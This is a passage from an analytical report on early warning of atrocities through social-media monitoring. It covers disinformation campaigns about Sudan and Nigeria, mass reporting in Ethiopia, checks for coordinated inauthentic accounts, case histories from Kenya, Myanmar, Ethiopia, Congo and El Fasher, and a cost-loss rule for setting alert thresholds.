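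Gerrit Kurtz, a conflict researcher in Berlin, told DW that disinformation from Sudan appears to be aimed more at the outside world, where many powers have a stake in the war. After El Fasher fell, Beam Reports identified a campaign claiming that Islamists were slaughtering Sudan's Christians. Middle East Eye's *Emirati, Israeli and far-right influencers 'invented Christian killings in Sudan'* (2025) reports that the accounts reused images of the RSF's own victims with new captions. One post claimed the army had killed two million Christians, a figure no credible source supports. Beam Reports concluded that the campaign was meant to shift blame from the RSF and win foreign sympathy. One influencer who had shared the images apologised.

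A related dispute, over casualty data rather than public sentiment, preceded American threats of force in Nigeria. It involved no monitoring software. On 1 November 2025 President Trump said that the United States might send forces into Nigeria because of the killing of Christians there. Intersociety, a Nigerian campaign group, had reported that jihadists killed more than 7,000 Christians between January and early August. BBC journalists counted about 3,000 deaths in the news stories that Intersociety cited, and about half the stories didn't give the victims' religion. ACLED, which records attacks on civilians of every faith, counted just under 53,000 deaths since 2009. On 25 December US forces struck militants in north-western Nigeria with the government's cooperation.

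Both the violence and the dispute about its scale were real. The totals differed partly because people disagreed about which deaths to count as religious killings. Intersociety's figures, which nobody could reproduce, were circulating widely while a government was considering force. That does not show that the figures caused the threat or that anybody made them up. An index of hate speech with an undisclosed method could be used in the same way.

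Slanted reports can also prompt an attack. A person who works with Sudan's Emergency Response Rooms, volunteer neighbourhood groups that run kitchens and clinics, told the Thomson Foundation that a drone strike killed six volunteers and three children at a relief kitchen within 48 hours of a Facebook post. In the post, an influencer aligned with the army accused volunteers in the Shambat district of working with the RSF. This is one person's account, and the order of events doesn't prove that the post caused the strike. If it did, one post was enough to direct an armed force to a target, and an alert based on the volume of posts would have missed it.

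Wording can also bias software that sorts event reports. Muki and Owolabi found that the word "unprovoked" flipped a fifth of the labels they tested in Nigeria. A party that writes many of the first reports of each clash can shape the record this way without inventing anything.

### Rival groups that report each other

Mass reporting uses a platform's complaint system to silence an opponent. Chala interviewed 20 Ethiopian fact-checkers and people who answer hate speech, including the administrators of opposing political pages. They described a recognisable pattern in which a post that is doing well suddenly attracts many complaints. Getachew, who works for a civil society organisation, said, "People use platform rules as weapons in political conflict."

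Some of these reports concern genuine hate speech. Chala argues that platforms treat them all as the same signal, which they use to update account reputations and retrain classifiers. If so, an organised group could help teach a classifier that its rivals' ordinary vocabulary is hateful. The interviews are good evidence that rival groups report each other, because people on opposing sides describe it. They can't show how often this reporting succeeds, and platforms don't publish figures on it.

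Removals obtained this way distort an outside monitor's index, as the closure of RSF pages did in Sudan. A monitoring team should not treat the number of removed or reported posts as a measure of hostility. If it runs its own complaint form, it needs to record which reports arrive together and whether the same people keep reporting the same opponents.

### What the evidence shows about deceived monitors

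None of these cases shows an automated monitor being tricked into setting off a military intervention, sanctions or an evacuation. In the Algerian case, a diplomat relied on a false photograph. In Kosovo, the rebels hoped that violence would attract foreign governments, and no automated monitor was involved. *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* argues that fake networks can weaken early warning by spreading many rival explanations during the critical days. I think that is likely, but it is an inference from what the networks posted, and the paper doesn't identify a warning that failed because of them.

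There is better evidence for the separate parts of this kind of manipulation. Fake networks have operated during and after atrocities, false evidence has reached the UN, armed groups have tried to draw outsiders into conflicts, and monitoring teams pass their findings to decision-makers. It is reasonable to expect that someone will combine these parts, and to prepare for that.

An actual case of such manipulation might go unnoticed. Agencies seldom publish which signal led to which decision, and a party that fooled one would have no reason to say so. A team can make such a case easier to find by recording what each alert led to and saving the posts behind it, since platforms may later delete them.

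### How to check a surge

Before acting on a sudden rise, a team needs to know whether many people are posting or a few people are running many accounts. CDAC Network's *Tipsheet* advises humanitarian workers to look for patterns across accounts instead of judging posts one by one. The signs it lists are accounts created at about the same time, similar posts published together, and a lot of activity from outside the country.

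Account age is the easiest sign to check. Of the 5,881 accounts on one of the November hashtags about Sudan, 4,787 (81 per cent) dated from a single five-month period, and about 2,500 came from one month. If a platform's users had joined at an even rate over five years, about 8 per cent would have joined in any five months. A better baseline is the accounts that discuss the same war in an ordinary week, because a war brings many genuine newcomers online. Old accounts aren't necessarily safe either. Some in the long-running Sudan network dated from 2009 but had been almost inactive until around 2022, so it helps to check when an account began writing about the conflict as well as its creation date.

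Timing is harder to interpret. The spike on X on 27 October coincided with the killings in El Fasher, so the obvious explanation is that many people were horrified. The November hashtags rose and fell one after another, at similar sizes, with no matching series of events. A surge that follows no event deserves more suspicion, but a matching event doesn't prove that a surge is genuine because, as CDAC Network notes, inauthentic networks also boost real people's posts about real events.

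Copied text shows coordination, but not necessarily deception. During the war in Tigray, which began in November 2020, Tigrayans abroad organised Twitter campaigns with ready-written messages that supporters could post with a click. Many supporters had opened accounts for the purpose. Supporters of the Ethiopian government ran rival campaigns with similar methods and dismissed the Tigrayan ones as disinformation. *Dueling Information Campaigns* (2021), by Claire Wilmot, Ellen Tveteraas and Alexi Drew, found many real people behind both efforts, as well as misleading claims. Most bot checks would have flagged new accounts posting identical text, even though relatives abroad were among the few people able to speak up while phone lines to Tigray were down.

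Platforms define manipulation differently. Facebook's definition of coordinated inauthentic behaviour, quoted in EU DisinfoLab (2021), requires a network that relies centrally on fake accounts to mislead people about who is behind it. By that definition, a campaign of real people who copy and paste under their own names isn't inauthentic. Twitter's rules were broader and covered spam in general. IFTAS's *Coordinated Inauthentic Behaviour (CIB)*, guidance for people who moderate smaller social networks, warns against mistaking a genuine community campaign for a fake one.

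A fourth check is to map who interacts with whom. The analyst draws each account as a point and links accounts that reply to or repost each other. In a real argument, many accounts have several links. In the November network, about 95 per cent of accounts had at most two links, and most of those accounts were linked only to themselves. A small core wrote posts that hundreds of others reposted. Many real people also post without replying to anyone, so the analyst again needs an ordinary week for comparison.

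An account's apparent location is weak evidence of whether it is genuine. The November accounts appeared to be scattered from Switzerland to Costa Rica, probably because the operators disguised their connections, and a real Sudanese refugee might also be posting from Switzerland.

No single sign is enough to identify a fake account, and even a combination of signs will wrongly flag some real people. The classifier in the invented example at the start found 80 per cent of hateful posts and wrongly flagged 5 per cent of the rest. If fake accounts were detected with the same error rates, and one account in ten were fake, more than a third of the flagged accounts would belong to real people. In a war, these people may be members of the community under threat. Showing the index both with and without the suspect accounts is safer than deleting them. If hate speech doubles in both versions, fake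 accounts don't explain the rise. If the rise appears only when the suspect accounts are included, someone should check them by hand before anyone relies on the figure.

The most valuable check is to have someone who knows the place ask people there what they have seen. Reports count as independent only if they don't trace back to the same post. The Thomson Foundation found that disinformation about Sudan often starts on one platform and then spreads across others to create an illusion of credibility. Five websites that repeat one TikTok video count as one source. A search for earlier copies of the hanging photograph would have led back to Chad.

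Offline checks are hardest where they matter most. After the RSF took El Fasher, journalists, aid agencies and UN investigators couldn't enter the city. Satellite images of empty markets and suspected burial sites contradicted the claim that life was returning, but they took time to analyse. Phoning residents can endanger them, and those under an armed group's control may not be free to answer honestly. When nobody can confirm or refute a threat, the team should say so in the alert and not treat the threat as false.

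A fake surge may still be dangerous. Invented warnings can send frightened people out with weapons, as they might have done in Myanmar, and a false accusation can make a relief kitchen a target. The team can use the check to judge whether the posts show what a community thinks, but judging whether anyone is in danger requires different clues. CDAC Network advises watching for when general abuse turns into talk of particular people, places and dates.

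### The CDAC and Valent pilot in Sudan

Outside observers can't see the internet addresses and login records that would connect accounts most reliably, and most aid agencies lack the staff to map networks themselves. In August 2025 CDAC began a pilot with Valent, a company whose AI model mapped inauthentic networks and the stories they were pushing. CDAC turned the results into short updates in Arabic and English for Sudanese and international organisations.

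CDAC reported on the pilot in March 2026. Local Emergency Response Rooms and international partners compared the model's findings with what they knew, and the findings generally matched. This is encouraging but limited evidence. A volunteer in Omdurman can confirm that a rumour is going round or that a convoy was stopped, but usually can't tell whether the account spreading the rumour is fake. CDAC was also judging its own project, and its list of lessons gives no error rates.

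The model's most important limit was that it recognised patterns inside a predefined set of networks but couldn't judge whether anything outside them was authentic. It is therefore useful for following a known operation but weak against a new one. Nearly half the accounts on one of the November hashtags were created within a single month, so a set of networks fixed before then would have contained few of them. A user who saw no warning might have taken the posts as genuine, much as a dashboard shows no hate speech in a language its classifier can't process. The tool should label each account as part of a known network, checked and not linked to one, or not assessed. Most accounts will usually fall in the last group.

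The model also couldn't show how far a story had spread beyond the mapped networks, or whether it had done any harm. Humanitarian staff found it hard to understand how the model reached its conclusions. CDAC warns that AI can seem free of bias, which makes people less likely to question it. An agency that can't explain why it called a group of accounts fake will struggle to defend the decision when those accounts belong to one side of a war, as they usually will.

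The work took longer than the partners had hoped. Valent's model needed long training to recognise protection risks and to connect everyday Sudanese speech with humanitarian vocabulary. Staff on both sides had to learn what the tool could do, and the local groups whose knowledge made the checks possible often had very poor internet. CDAC recommends that such projects pay for satellite internet and shared connections. For an agency with a small budget, that may well be a better first purchase than the detection software, because local contacts can also warn of threats that nobody posts online.

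### Accounts run with AI

The checks described so far work best against large, careless networks. The third network in *Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* had only about 50 accounts, which AI ran or helped to run, mostly in the second half of 2025. They wrote in Arabic and English and spent much of their time replying to journalists, activists and influencers. Most of their posts were about sport, technology, motor racing or self-improvement. A smaller share were about Sudan, and these blamed the army and praised the Emirates.

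Each account in the network looked plausible by itself. Together the accounts wrote only about 30 original posts a day, so there was no sudden surge, and several were old accounts that somebody had wiped and reused. Comparing the accounts revealed the coordination. Several used identical phrases such as "Brotherhood's Butler", their biographies were similar, and nearly all the posts came through X's website. Some people who argued with the accounts accused them of being bots. Most of the network had disappeared by the end of 2025.

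Some of the other evidence is weak. The analysis treats heavy use of dashes and awkward idioms as marks of machine writing, but real people also write with AI tools. A Sudanese activist, for example, may use one to translate a post into English. The repeated phrases are better evidence, though an operator could avoid them by asking for more varied text. Researchers can describe only the networks they catch, so these 50 accounts don't show how many better-hidden ones went unnoticed.

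A small network like this would barely affect an index of hate speech. Thirty posts a day is about 900 a month, or roughly 1 per cent of Build Up's October collection on Sudan. The accounts drew about 137,000 views in three months, while the November hashtags drew more than 91 million. The risk is greater for people who treat individual posts as voices from Sudan, such as journalists looking for a quotation or analysts choosing examples for a weekly briefing. They should quote an account as evidence of local opinion only when someone trustworthy can identify its owner.

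*Enabling Atrocity in the MENA and Sudan* raises a further risk for teams that ask a chatbot to summarise a crisis. If the chatbot searches the web, it may repeat material from fake accounts without naming the source. The report does not show this happening in Sudan. Teams can reduce the risk by giving the chatbot only posts they have already collected and checked, and by requiring a link to the original post for every claim in the summary.

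## What happened after past warnings

A team that has checked a surge and believes it is real still depends on other people to act on it. Judging a past deployment means asking whether anyone produced a signal, whether it was right, who received it and what they did. The result is a correct warning that somebody acted on, a correct warning that people ignored, a false alarm, or a miss, meaning violence with no warning.

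In the best-documented cases, people rather than classifiers produced the warnings. Kenyan monitors read posts by hand, activists emailed Facebook, villagers sent text messages and analysts studied satellite images. These cases are good evidence of what happens after someone receives a warning, though they provide little evidence about software.

### Hatebase, 2013 to 2022

The Sentinel Project, a Canadian non-profit that works with communities at risk of mass atrocities, launched Hatebase in April 2013. Volunteers submitted hateful words, noting the group each word attacked and where people used it, and software searched for those words, mostly on Twitter. The Sentinel Project's *Hatebase* (2022) reports more than 2,300 terms in over 90 languages and about 650,000 sightings, meaning posts that used a term with hostile intent. Hundreds of organisations used Hatebase. Its designers wanted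 it to help agencies decide where to send people and to serve as a possible early indicator of violence.

The collecting program searched for one term every ten minutes. If it worked through all 2,300 terms in a single queue, it searched for each one about every 16 days, or every eight if it used only the 1,200 or so root words. A rumour can start a riot much faster than that. A second program applied language rules to classify whether a tweet was really hostile, but it produced a reasonably definite result only about 40 per cent of the time. The software could also place about 40 per cent of tweets on a map. If the two rates were independent, roughly one tweet in six had both a reasonably definite result and a location.

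By 2022 the Sentinel Project was testing a neural network to replace the rules. The network performed poorly on very short messages, which are common in hate speech. The project recommended using such models to filter messages for human reviewers and advised against relying on them for information about immediate risk. According to later notices on Hatebase's site, the team retired Hatebase in 2022 to concentrate on other work, deleted the user data and kept the site as an archive.

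Hatebase ran for nearly a decade in 175 countries, but it fits none of the four outcomes because nobody published what its signals led to. Hatebase told non-profits that such data had influenced what the Sentinel Project did in the Democratic Republic of Congo, Kenya and Myanmar, but it didn't identify a specific sighting, decision or result. Nobody counted the surges that led to nothing, either. Deleting the user data probably destroyed some of the best evidence of who had relied on Hatebase.

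### Umati and the Kenyan election of 2013

Violence after Kenya's disputed election of December 2007 killed more than 1,000 people and drove over half a million from their homes. Before the next presidential election, in March 2013, two Nairobi organisations, iHub Research and Ushahidi, set up a monitoring project called Umati. Five people, later six, read Facebook, Twitter, blogs and newspaper comments for eight hours a day, in English, Swahili, Sheng (a Kenyan slang) and the languages of the country's largest ethnic groups.

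The monitors used Susan Benesch's test for "dangerous speech", meaning speech with a reasonable chance of helping to bring about violence. They rated the speaker's influence and how inflammatory the words were, then put each post into one of three classes. iHub's *Umati* (2013) describes the top class, extremely dangerous speech, as clear or implied calls to beat, evict or kill, usually from people with moderate to high influence over their audience. Staff forwarded those posts to Uchaguzi, an election-reporting system that passed information to partners such as the police.

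One of the few documented cases of monitoring leading directly to a response comes from Kenya's 2013 elections. *Countering Dangerous Speech to Prevent Mass Violence During Kenya's 2013 Elections* (Benesch, 2014) reports that monitors collected 5,683 examples of hateful speech in eight months and placed about 1,400 in the most severe category. *Building an Intelligent Umati Monitor* (iHub, 2015) gives a total of more than 7,000 for the same work and doesn't explain the difference. In January 2013 the monitors saw hateful posts becoming more numerous and more vicious. Benesch, who advised the project, and her colleagues responded by starting Nipe Ukweli ("Give me truth"), a campaign encouraging Kenyans to question inflammatory rumours.

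The government did less with it. Kenya's National Cohesion and Integration Commission (NCIC), which investigates ethnic hate speech, had opened six formal investigations by July 2013, and prosecutors had charged one person, a well-known blogger who denied the accusation. *Too Little Action on Hate Speech* (Kaberia, 2013) reports that the commission blamed its limited powers, saying it could investigate only after receiving a complaint. Two senior Kenyan lawyers disagreed, and one cited the section of the law that lets the commission investigate on its own initiative. Facebook refused the commission's request to remove a page full of ethnic threats. A lack of training wasn't the obvious obstacle, since the NCIC had trained more than 400 police officers to track and prosecute hate speech.

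Kenya's election then passed without mass violence. Kenyans waited five tense days for the result, and the losing candidate took his complaint to the Supreme Court. The worst attack came the night before the vote, when a separatist group killed at least 13 people in and around Mombasa and Kilifi. Organised attackers reveal little in public posts, so the people monitoring those posts probably did not see this attack coming.

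The rest may not have been a false alarm. In its report for March, quoted by IWPR, a non-profit that trains and supports journalists, Umati took the view that much of the violence had moved online. iHub concluded that nobody should rely on online hate speech alone as a sign of coming violence, because a quarter of the posts called for killing, beating or eviction and yet the country stayed mostly calm.

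But many people were working to keep the peace. Newspapers and broadcasters held back alarming stories, donors paid for peace campaigns, and the International Criminal Court was prosecuting politicians over the previous violence. Benesch thinks the appeals for peace together played a significant part, but that nobody can measure what each effort contributed. *Elections and Violent Conflict in Kenya* (Elder, Stigant and Claes, 2014) drew on discussions in ten counties, where Kenyans gave peacebuilders less credit. Most participants attributed the calm to fear and memories of 2007. Some objected to the word "peaceful" because sporadic fighting had broken out in poor, mixed districts of Nairobi, Kisumu and Mombasa. Participants valued the national early-warning system for identifying likely trouble spots but thought it too inflexible to deal with violence outside the election period.

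The national outcome therefore can't show whether Umati gave a correct warning that people acted on or a false alarm. A comparison between places might have shown which. The monitors' form had a box for the location a post threatened, so a team could check whether threatened towns saw more trouble than similar towns nobody mentioned. iHub also admits that tired monitors flagged harmless posts and overlooked hateful ones, but gives no numbers for either. Kenya's supporters still backed the idea, and UNDP's *PBF Project Progress Report* (2023) covers another early-warning project against hate speech, ahead of the 2022 election.

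### Myanmar

Umati's team had to look for people willing to act on its warnings, while the activists who warned about Myanmar knew to tell Facebook, because it controlled the posts they were worried about.

In August 2018 Reuters reconstructed several of these contacts, the earliest from 2013. In May 2015 David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Yangon, told staff at Facebook's headquarters that the platform could play the role in Myanmar that radio had played in Rwanda. Early that year Facebook had two Burmese speakers reviewing posts. The activists could already point to the Mandalay riots of July 2014, in which two people died after a false rape accusation against a Muslim tea-shop owner spread on Facebook.

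In August 2017, after Rohingya militants attacked police posts, Myanmar's army began the operations that drove more than 700,000 Rohingya into Bangladesh. Médecins Sans Frontières estimated from surveys of refugees that violence killed at least 6,700 people in the first month. Facebook admitted in November 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence. By the end of that year it had about 100 Burmese-speaking reviewers.

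The activists' warning was correct, but Facebook mostly ignored it. They warned over several years that hatred was rising, not that an attack would come in a particular month. Nobody recorded how many of the posts they reported were harmless. Soldiers under orders did much of the killing, so removing posts earlier might have reduced public support for the operations without stopping them.

Facebook did act on a correct warning in September 2017, but late. Chain messages were telling Buddhists and Muslims that the other side was about to attack, and six Myanmar organisations found them and emailed their contacts at the company. The following April Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, described this in an interview as a case of the company's systems detecting a problem. The six organisations replied in an open letter that they had detected the messages themselves. By their account,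 the warning reached the right people more than four days after the first messages, and only because they knew senior staff personally. By then the messages had spread across the country and led to at least three violent incidents. An organisation without such contacts might have got no response.

### Facebook in Ethiopia

Facebook's own staff warned the company about Ethiopia in March 2021, four months into the war in Tigray. According to CNN, which read their internal report, a team had found that armed groups were using the platform to incite violence against ethnic minorities and had judged the existing countermeasures inadequate. The report is among the Facebook Papers, internal documents that former employee Frances Haugen leaked that year.

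Facebook sounded more confident in public. According to Rest of World's *AI moderation is no match for hate speech in Ethiopian languages* (2023), Zuckerberg told the US Congress in 2021 that AI identified over 95 per cent of hate speech content. That figure is the share of the hate speech Facebook took down that its software had found before any user complained. It is not recall, because it leaves out the hate speech the company never found. The leaked documents include estimates that Facebook acted on 3 to 5 per cent of all hate speech.

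Meareg Amare, a Tigrayan chemistry professor, taught at Bahir Dar University in the Amhara region. In October 2021, Facebook posts identified him, showed his photograph and accused him of supporting the Tigrayan forces. His son Abrham says he reported the posts repeatedly. On 3 November, gunmen shot Meareg outside his home. About a week later, Abrham says, Facebook told him it had removed one of the posts.

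If that account is right, Facebook ignored a correct and unusually specific warning, with a name, a face and a town. No classifier had to find the posts, because a user had already reported them. Quicker removal might not have saved Meareg, though, since local people had already seen the accusations. Rest of World also treats the likely effect of better moderation in Tigray as hard to know.

Abrham Meareg sued Meta, Facebook's parent company, in Kenya in December 2022, together with Fisseha Tekle, an Ethiopian human rights researcher, and the Katiba Institute, a Kenyan legal organisation. They chose Kenya because contractors in Nairobi had moderated content for the region. They want Meta to employ more moderators, change how its software promotes violent posts and pay into a fund for victims. Meta argued that Kenyan courts had no authority over it. In April 2025 the High Court in Nairobi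 ruled that it could hear the case, but did not decide whether Meta was responsible for the killing.

In Ethiopia, the government, civil society groups and local communities also run a system called Conflict Early Warning and Rapid Response. Local monitors send in reports, and the local administration checks these, along with any reports from social media, before anyone acts. According to a review relayed by Panic, monitors reported 166 conflict cases in the first year of an upgraded version, and communities and officials dealt with 58 per cent of them, about 96, without involving higher levels. The partners count these as correct warnings that people acted on, but a closed case is not necessarily a prevented killing, and the review's published figures don't include false reports or cases that monitors missed. The pilot covered parts of Oromia and Gambela but not Tigray, where the government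 was itself fighting the war. It is hard to see how a system it helped run could have worked there.

### Phones and peacekeepers in eastern Congo

Between 2009 and 2011, Peter van der Windt and Macartan Humphreys of Columbia University ran a project called Voix des Kivus in South Kivu, a province of eastern Congo. They picked 18 villages at random and gave phones to three people in each: a representative of the traditional chief, one from the women's association, and one elected by the villagers. These people sent text messages about events such as attacks or the arrival of displaced families. The researchers called this crowdseeding. Because they knew who held the phones, they could compare reports from the same village and ask about a sudden silence, which is impossible when the reports come from anonymous strangers.

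Voix des Kivus worked as a way of collecting data, and van der Windt and Humphreys used the results in a 2016 paper to study whether aid affects conflict. Their evaluation covers how reliable the reports were and what researchers could learn from them, but not whether anybody went to help a village that reported danger. Like Hatebase, the project produced signals whose consequences nobody tracked, though its signals were at least tied to a known place and person.

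The UN peacekeeping mission in Congo has soldiers it can send in response to warnings. *Predict and prevent*, by Duursma and Karlsrud, describes the Community Alert Networks that UN missions use, in which locally recruited assistants gather warnings of threats from village security committees. In Congo, the mission gave the committees and assistants SIM cards so that poorer people could report too, but some areas have no signal.

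Alert networks did not always bring help, even when their alerts were correct. On 6 June 2014, attackers killed at least 30 people in Mutarule, a village in South Kivu. Human Rights Watch found that Congolese soldiers and UN peacekeepers a few kilometres away learned of the attack soon after it began but did not intervene.

Figures for UN missions as a whole suggest that Mutarule was not an isolated case. In 2014 the UN's internal inspectors reported that missions with a mandate to protect civilians had responded immediately to 101 (20 per cent) of 507 incidents involving civilians between 2010 and 2013. Duursma and Karlsrud cite another inspection, which found that UN missions took an average of 2.8 days to react to an attack on civilians. Both figures describe reactions to attacks, not to advance warnings, and a few very slow cases could have raised the average. Even so, a forecast giving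 two days' notice won't help much if a mission needs days to react to an attack that has already happened.

### El Fasher, 2024 to 2025

El Fasher probably had the most public warnings of any of these places. In April 2024, as the RSF closed in, the US ambassador to the UN said the city was on the edge of a large-scale massacre. Satellite analysts at Yale University's Humanitarian Research Lab then published many reports showing burned villages, damaged hospitals and RSF positions. In August 2025 they showed that the RSF had built more than 31 kilometres of earth walls around the city since May, which would make it hard for civilians to escape. On 2 October Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called for urgent action to prevent large-scale, ethnically driven attacks. The city fell later that month, and the RSF killed thousands of people.

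Governments responded to these warnings with statements and sanctions, which did not protect the people in the city. In June 2024 the UN Security Council demanded that the RSF end the siege, but sent nobody to enforce it. That October the UN Secretary-General told the Council that the conditions for a successful protection force didn't exist, and in November Russia vetoed a resolution on protecting Sudanese civilians. In January 2025 the United States determined that the RSF had committed genocide and imposed sanctions on its leader. The *Guardian* reported in November 2025 that British officials had chosen the least ambitious of four plans for preventing atrocities in Sudan.

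The warnings about El Fasher were correct but did not lead to effective action, and they also show why long-running warnings lose their effect. An official who read in spring 2024 that an assault was imminent would have seen the city hold out for another 18 months. By the following summer, they could easily have taken a new warning for a repeat of the old one. The walls were new information because they suggested that the RSF meant to trap civilians. During a long siege, monitors are more likely to get attention by reporting changes like that than by repeating that the risk is extreme.

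### Weak information or lack of will

People who study early warning offer two main explanations for inaction. Decision-makers may have information too vague or unreliable to act on, or they may know enough but lack the will, means or legal authority. In *Warning Without Response*, Monnier, Benett and colleagues favor the second explanation. They attribute the failure to respond to an aversion to action caused by misaligned incentives and low tolerance for risk, rather than to weak evidence. But they also note that officials typically ask for more data and certainty before acting, that mandates are often unclear, and that staff or vehicles are sometimes unavailable.

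The table sets the cases against both explanations.

| Warning | Outcome | What the recipients knew | What held back a response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Umati, Kenya, 2013 | Correct warning with action, or a false alarm | Which groups people were threatening, and how often | The cohesion commission said it needed complaints |
| Attacks near Mombasa and Kilifi, 2013 | Probable miss | Little or nothing from online posts | Nobody had a specific warning |
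| Activists on Myanmar, 2013 to August 2017 | Correct warning, mostly ignored | Hatred was rising, but not when an attack would come | Few Burmese speakers at Facebook, and no control over the army |
| Chain messages in Myanmar, September 2017 | Correct warning, late action | The exact messages | No reliable way to reach Facebook |
| Meareg Amare, Ethiopia, 2021 | Correct warning, ignored, by his son's account | Name, photograph and accusation | Too few moderators, the lawsuit claims |
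| Mutarule, Congo, 2014 | Correct alert, no timely action | The place, during the attack | Peacekeepers nearby did not intervene |
| El Fasher, 2024 to 2025 | Correct warning, no effective action | The place, the attacker and the siege works | No force on the ground and a divided Security Council |

Weak information is a good explanation for inaction when the warning consisted only of hostile posts. Umati's monitors had collected about 1,400 calls to kill, beat or evict people, but an official who had sent troops across Kenya on that evidence would have looked foolish in April. Hatred in Myanmar had been rising for years before August 2017, and the posts could not show when the army would act.

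Uncertainty about the threat is a poor explanation for the other cases. At El Fasher the analysts could name the city and the attacking force, and they could measure the walls. The posts about Meareg Amare named the target. At Mutarule there was nothing left to predict. The UN inspectors' figure of 20 per cent is the best evidence on this point, because it covers attacks that no longer needed forecasting and missions that had the authority to use force. Better forecasts would not have changed much there. Some of the missing responses surely had practical causes, since a patrol may be a day's drive from a village and some missions may have learned of an attack only when it was over, but a more accurate classifier can't solve those problems.

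A warning can fail because its recipient lacks the will to act or lacks the authority. Peacekeepers in Congo had a mandate and often did not use it. In Darfur nobody had a mandate, because the joint UN and African Union force had closed at the end of 2020. Facebook had complete authority over its posts but none over Myanmar's soldiers. A team planning a system should find out which of these situations its intended recipient is in. A recipient with no authority needs a different request, such as passing the warning to the people in danger, rather than more convincing evidence.

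Sometimes the information exists but doesn't reach the people who need it. Duursma and Karlsrud point out that a unit inside a peacekeeping mission gains status by reporting to the mission's leaders, so it has little reason to share what it knows with other units. They consider a shared incident database a large improvement, though people still have to analyse the entries. Aid agencies in Somalia built a system for drought and flood warnings because useful information was not reaching decision-makers in time, according to the programme of the June 2026 Data for Peace conference, Uppsala University's *Agenda, Tuesday 16 June (Stockholm)*.

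Funding figures support the same conclusion as the peacekeeping figures. Dirk-Jan Omtzigt, chief economist of the UN's humanitarian office, told the workshop behind Panic's review that about half of humanitarian needs are foreseeable and a fifth highly predictable, while donors arrange only 1 per cent of the finance in advance. These figures cover all humanitarian needs, not only those caused by violence, but poor prediction is evidently not what stops donors from arranging more. Panic adds that a minister can learn from an accurate forecast what will happen if nobody acts, but not what to do.

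Four years later, *Turning Warnings into Action, and Action into Peace*, the NYU Center on International Cooperation's report on the June 2026 conference (lead author Panic), still treated it as an open question whether people in the field had closed the gap. The report places what AI can do among the opening topics and calls the trust, accountability and political will needed to make warnings usable the "harder questions". The UNSSC, the UN's staff college, which helped organise one of the panels, considers trust in data, analysis and institutions the defining challenge. Trust is part of both explanations, because an official who has good information but cannot tell that it is good may fail to act on it.

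### Why failures are easier to find than successes

These cases probably make the lack of will look worse than it is. Researchers go back to El Fasher and Myanmar because atrocities happened there, so the warnings they study are ones that proved correct. Officials at the time had warnings about many places and couldn't know which would prove correct. Nobody has published a list of the equally alarming warnings that came to nothing, so it is impossible to say how often ignoring a warning was reasonable.

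Successful prevention also makes correct warnings look like false alarms. Suppose a system issues 100 warnings, and 60 of them would be followed by violence if nobody responded. Responders act on 50 warnings, including 30 of those 60, and prevent violence in 15 cases. Violence then follows 45 warnings. An evaluator who treats every warning not followed by violence as a false alarm will count 55 false alarms, when the true number was 40. If responders prevented more of the violence, the system would look even less accurate.

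Massacres are also better documented, through court cases and UN inquiries, than quarrels calmed at a village meeting, which may get one line in a monthly report. Organisations that report successes are usually describing their own work. *Panic* repeats a claim that Sentry, which warns Syrians of air strikes seven to nine minutes ahead, has cut casualties by 20 to 30 per cent, but the review acknowledges that people in this field know the benefits of their tools mostly from anecdotes.

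In the Central African Republic, the charity Invisible Children linked more than 150 isolated communities by high-frequency radio so that they could warn each other about armed groups. A farmer from Rafai said that everyone who had received an alert was still alive. That may well be true, and it is what we would expect if the system worked. But we can't compare the claim with what happened in villages that received no alert, or weigh it against the false alarms that sent people into the bush.

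## Choosing a response and setting the alert threshold

Most alerts from a monitoring system will be false alarms, because violence in any one place in any one week is rare. A team that waits until it is sure will usually act too late, but a mission will soon run out of available soldiers if it sends them after every alert. The team therefore has to decide which responses a doubtful alert can justify.

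EUISS, the European Union's security research institute, advises organisations to list the actions they could take and only then choose an analytical tool. It observes that many build the data team first. The EU's early-warning system pairs slow measures, such as youth employment programmes, with estimates of risk one to four years ahead. A hate speech index can jump overnight, so it mostly helps people who can act within a day or two.

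### When an alert justifies acting

Weather forecasters use a simple rule for deciding when a storm warning is worth acting on, and it works for violence too. Let *P* be the chance of violence after an alert, *C* the cost of a response, and *L* the loss that the response would avert if violence really was coming. The team pays *C* whether or not violence comes. It saves *L* only when violence was coming, so on average it saves *P* × *L*. Responding is worthwhile when *P* × *L* is greater than *C*, and dividing both sides by *L* gives

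act when *P* > *C* / *L*

In an invented example, violence occurs in 2 per cent of district-weeks (one district watched for one week). The system issues an alert before 60 per cent of the violent district-weeks and gives a false alarm in 10 per cent of the others.

| | Violence | No violence | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 12 | 98 | 110 |
| No alert | 8 | 882 | 890 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

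After an alert, the chance of violence is 12 in 110, or about 11 per cent. A response is worthwhile if this chance exceeds its cost as a share of the loss it would avert. The alert therefore justifies a response that costs 5 per cent of that loss, but not one that costs 75 per cent.

If a response costs 1 unit and averts a loss of 20, responding to all 110 alerts costs 110 units and averts 240 in losses. If the response costs 15 units, responding to all the alerts costs 1,650 and still averts 240.

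The bottom row of the system's record shows that when there is no alert, the chance of violence is 8 in 890, or 0.9 per cent. A response that costs less than 0.9 per cent of the loss it would avert is therefore worth taking every week, whether or not there is an alert. The system changes the decision only for responses that cost between 0.9 and 11 per cent of that loss, so a team should check that it has some in that range before paying for the system.

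With these figures, violence follows about one alert in nine. Officials who are unwilling to put a monetary value on lives can instead answer the equivalent question of whether they would send this patrol nine times to have it in place for one outbreak of violence.

*L* should include only the harm a response would prevent, and the usual mistake is to count all the harm an attack would do. Suppose an attack would do 100 units of harm and a patrol costs 4. If the patrol prevents half the harm, the ratio is 4 to 50, or 8 per cent, and the alert justifies sending it. If it arrives late and prevents a tenth, the ratio is 40 per cent. A mission that needs days to move may therefore gain more from faster transport than from a better classifier. The cost must also include the harm a response does when the alarm is false, such as the meals residents miss after aid workers leave.

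### Where to set the threshold

Each response has its own ratio, so each needs its own alert threshold. A team might phone its contacts at a low level of the index and consider a patrol only at a higher one. Suppose the higher threshold catches 30 per cent of the violent weeks and gives false alarms in 2 per cent of the others. It would then produce about 26 alerts, 6 of them correct, so the chance of violence after an alert would be 23 per cent.

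For the response that costs 1 and averts 20, the lower level still has the larger net saving, 130 against 94, before allowing for the effect of false alarms. But people who receive many false alarms stop responding. Roulston and Smith (2004) found that, for weather warnings, a threshold above the cost-loss ratio can give a larger saving once the calculation includes this effect. If people act on half of the alerts at the lower level and nine tenths at the higher one, the net savings become 65 and 85, so the higher level is better. A team can find out which case applies by recording how many alerts its recipients act on.

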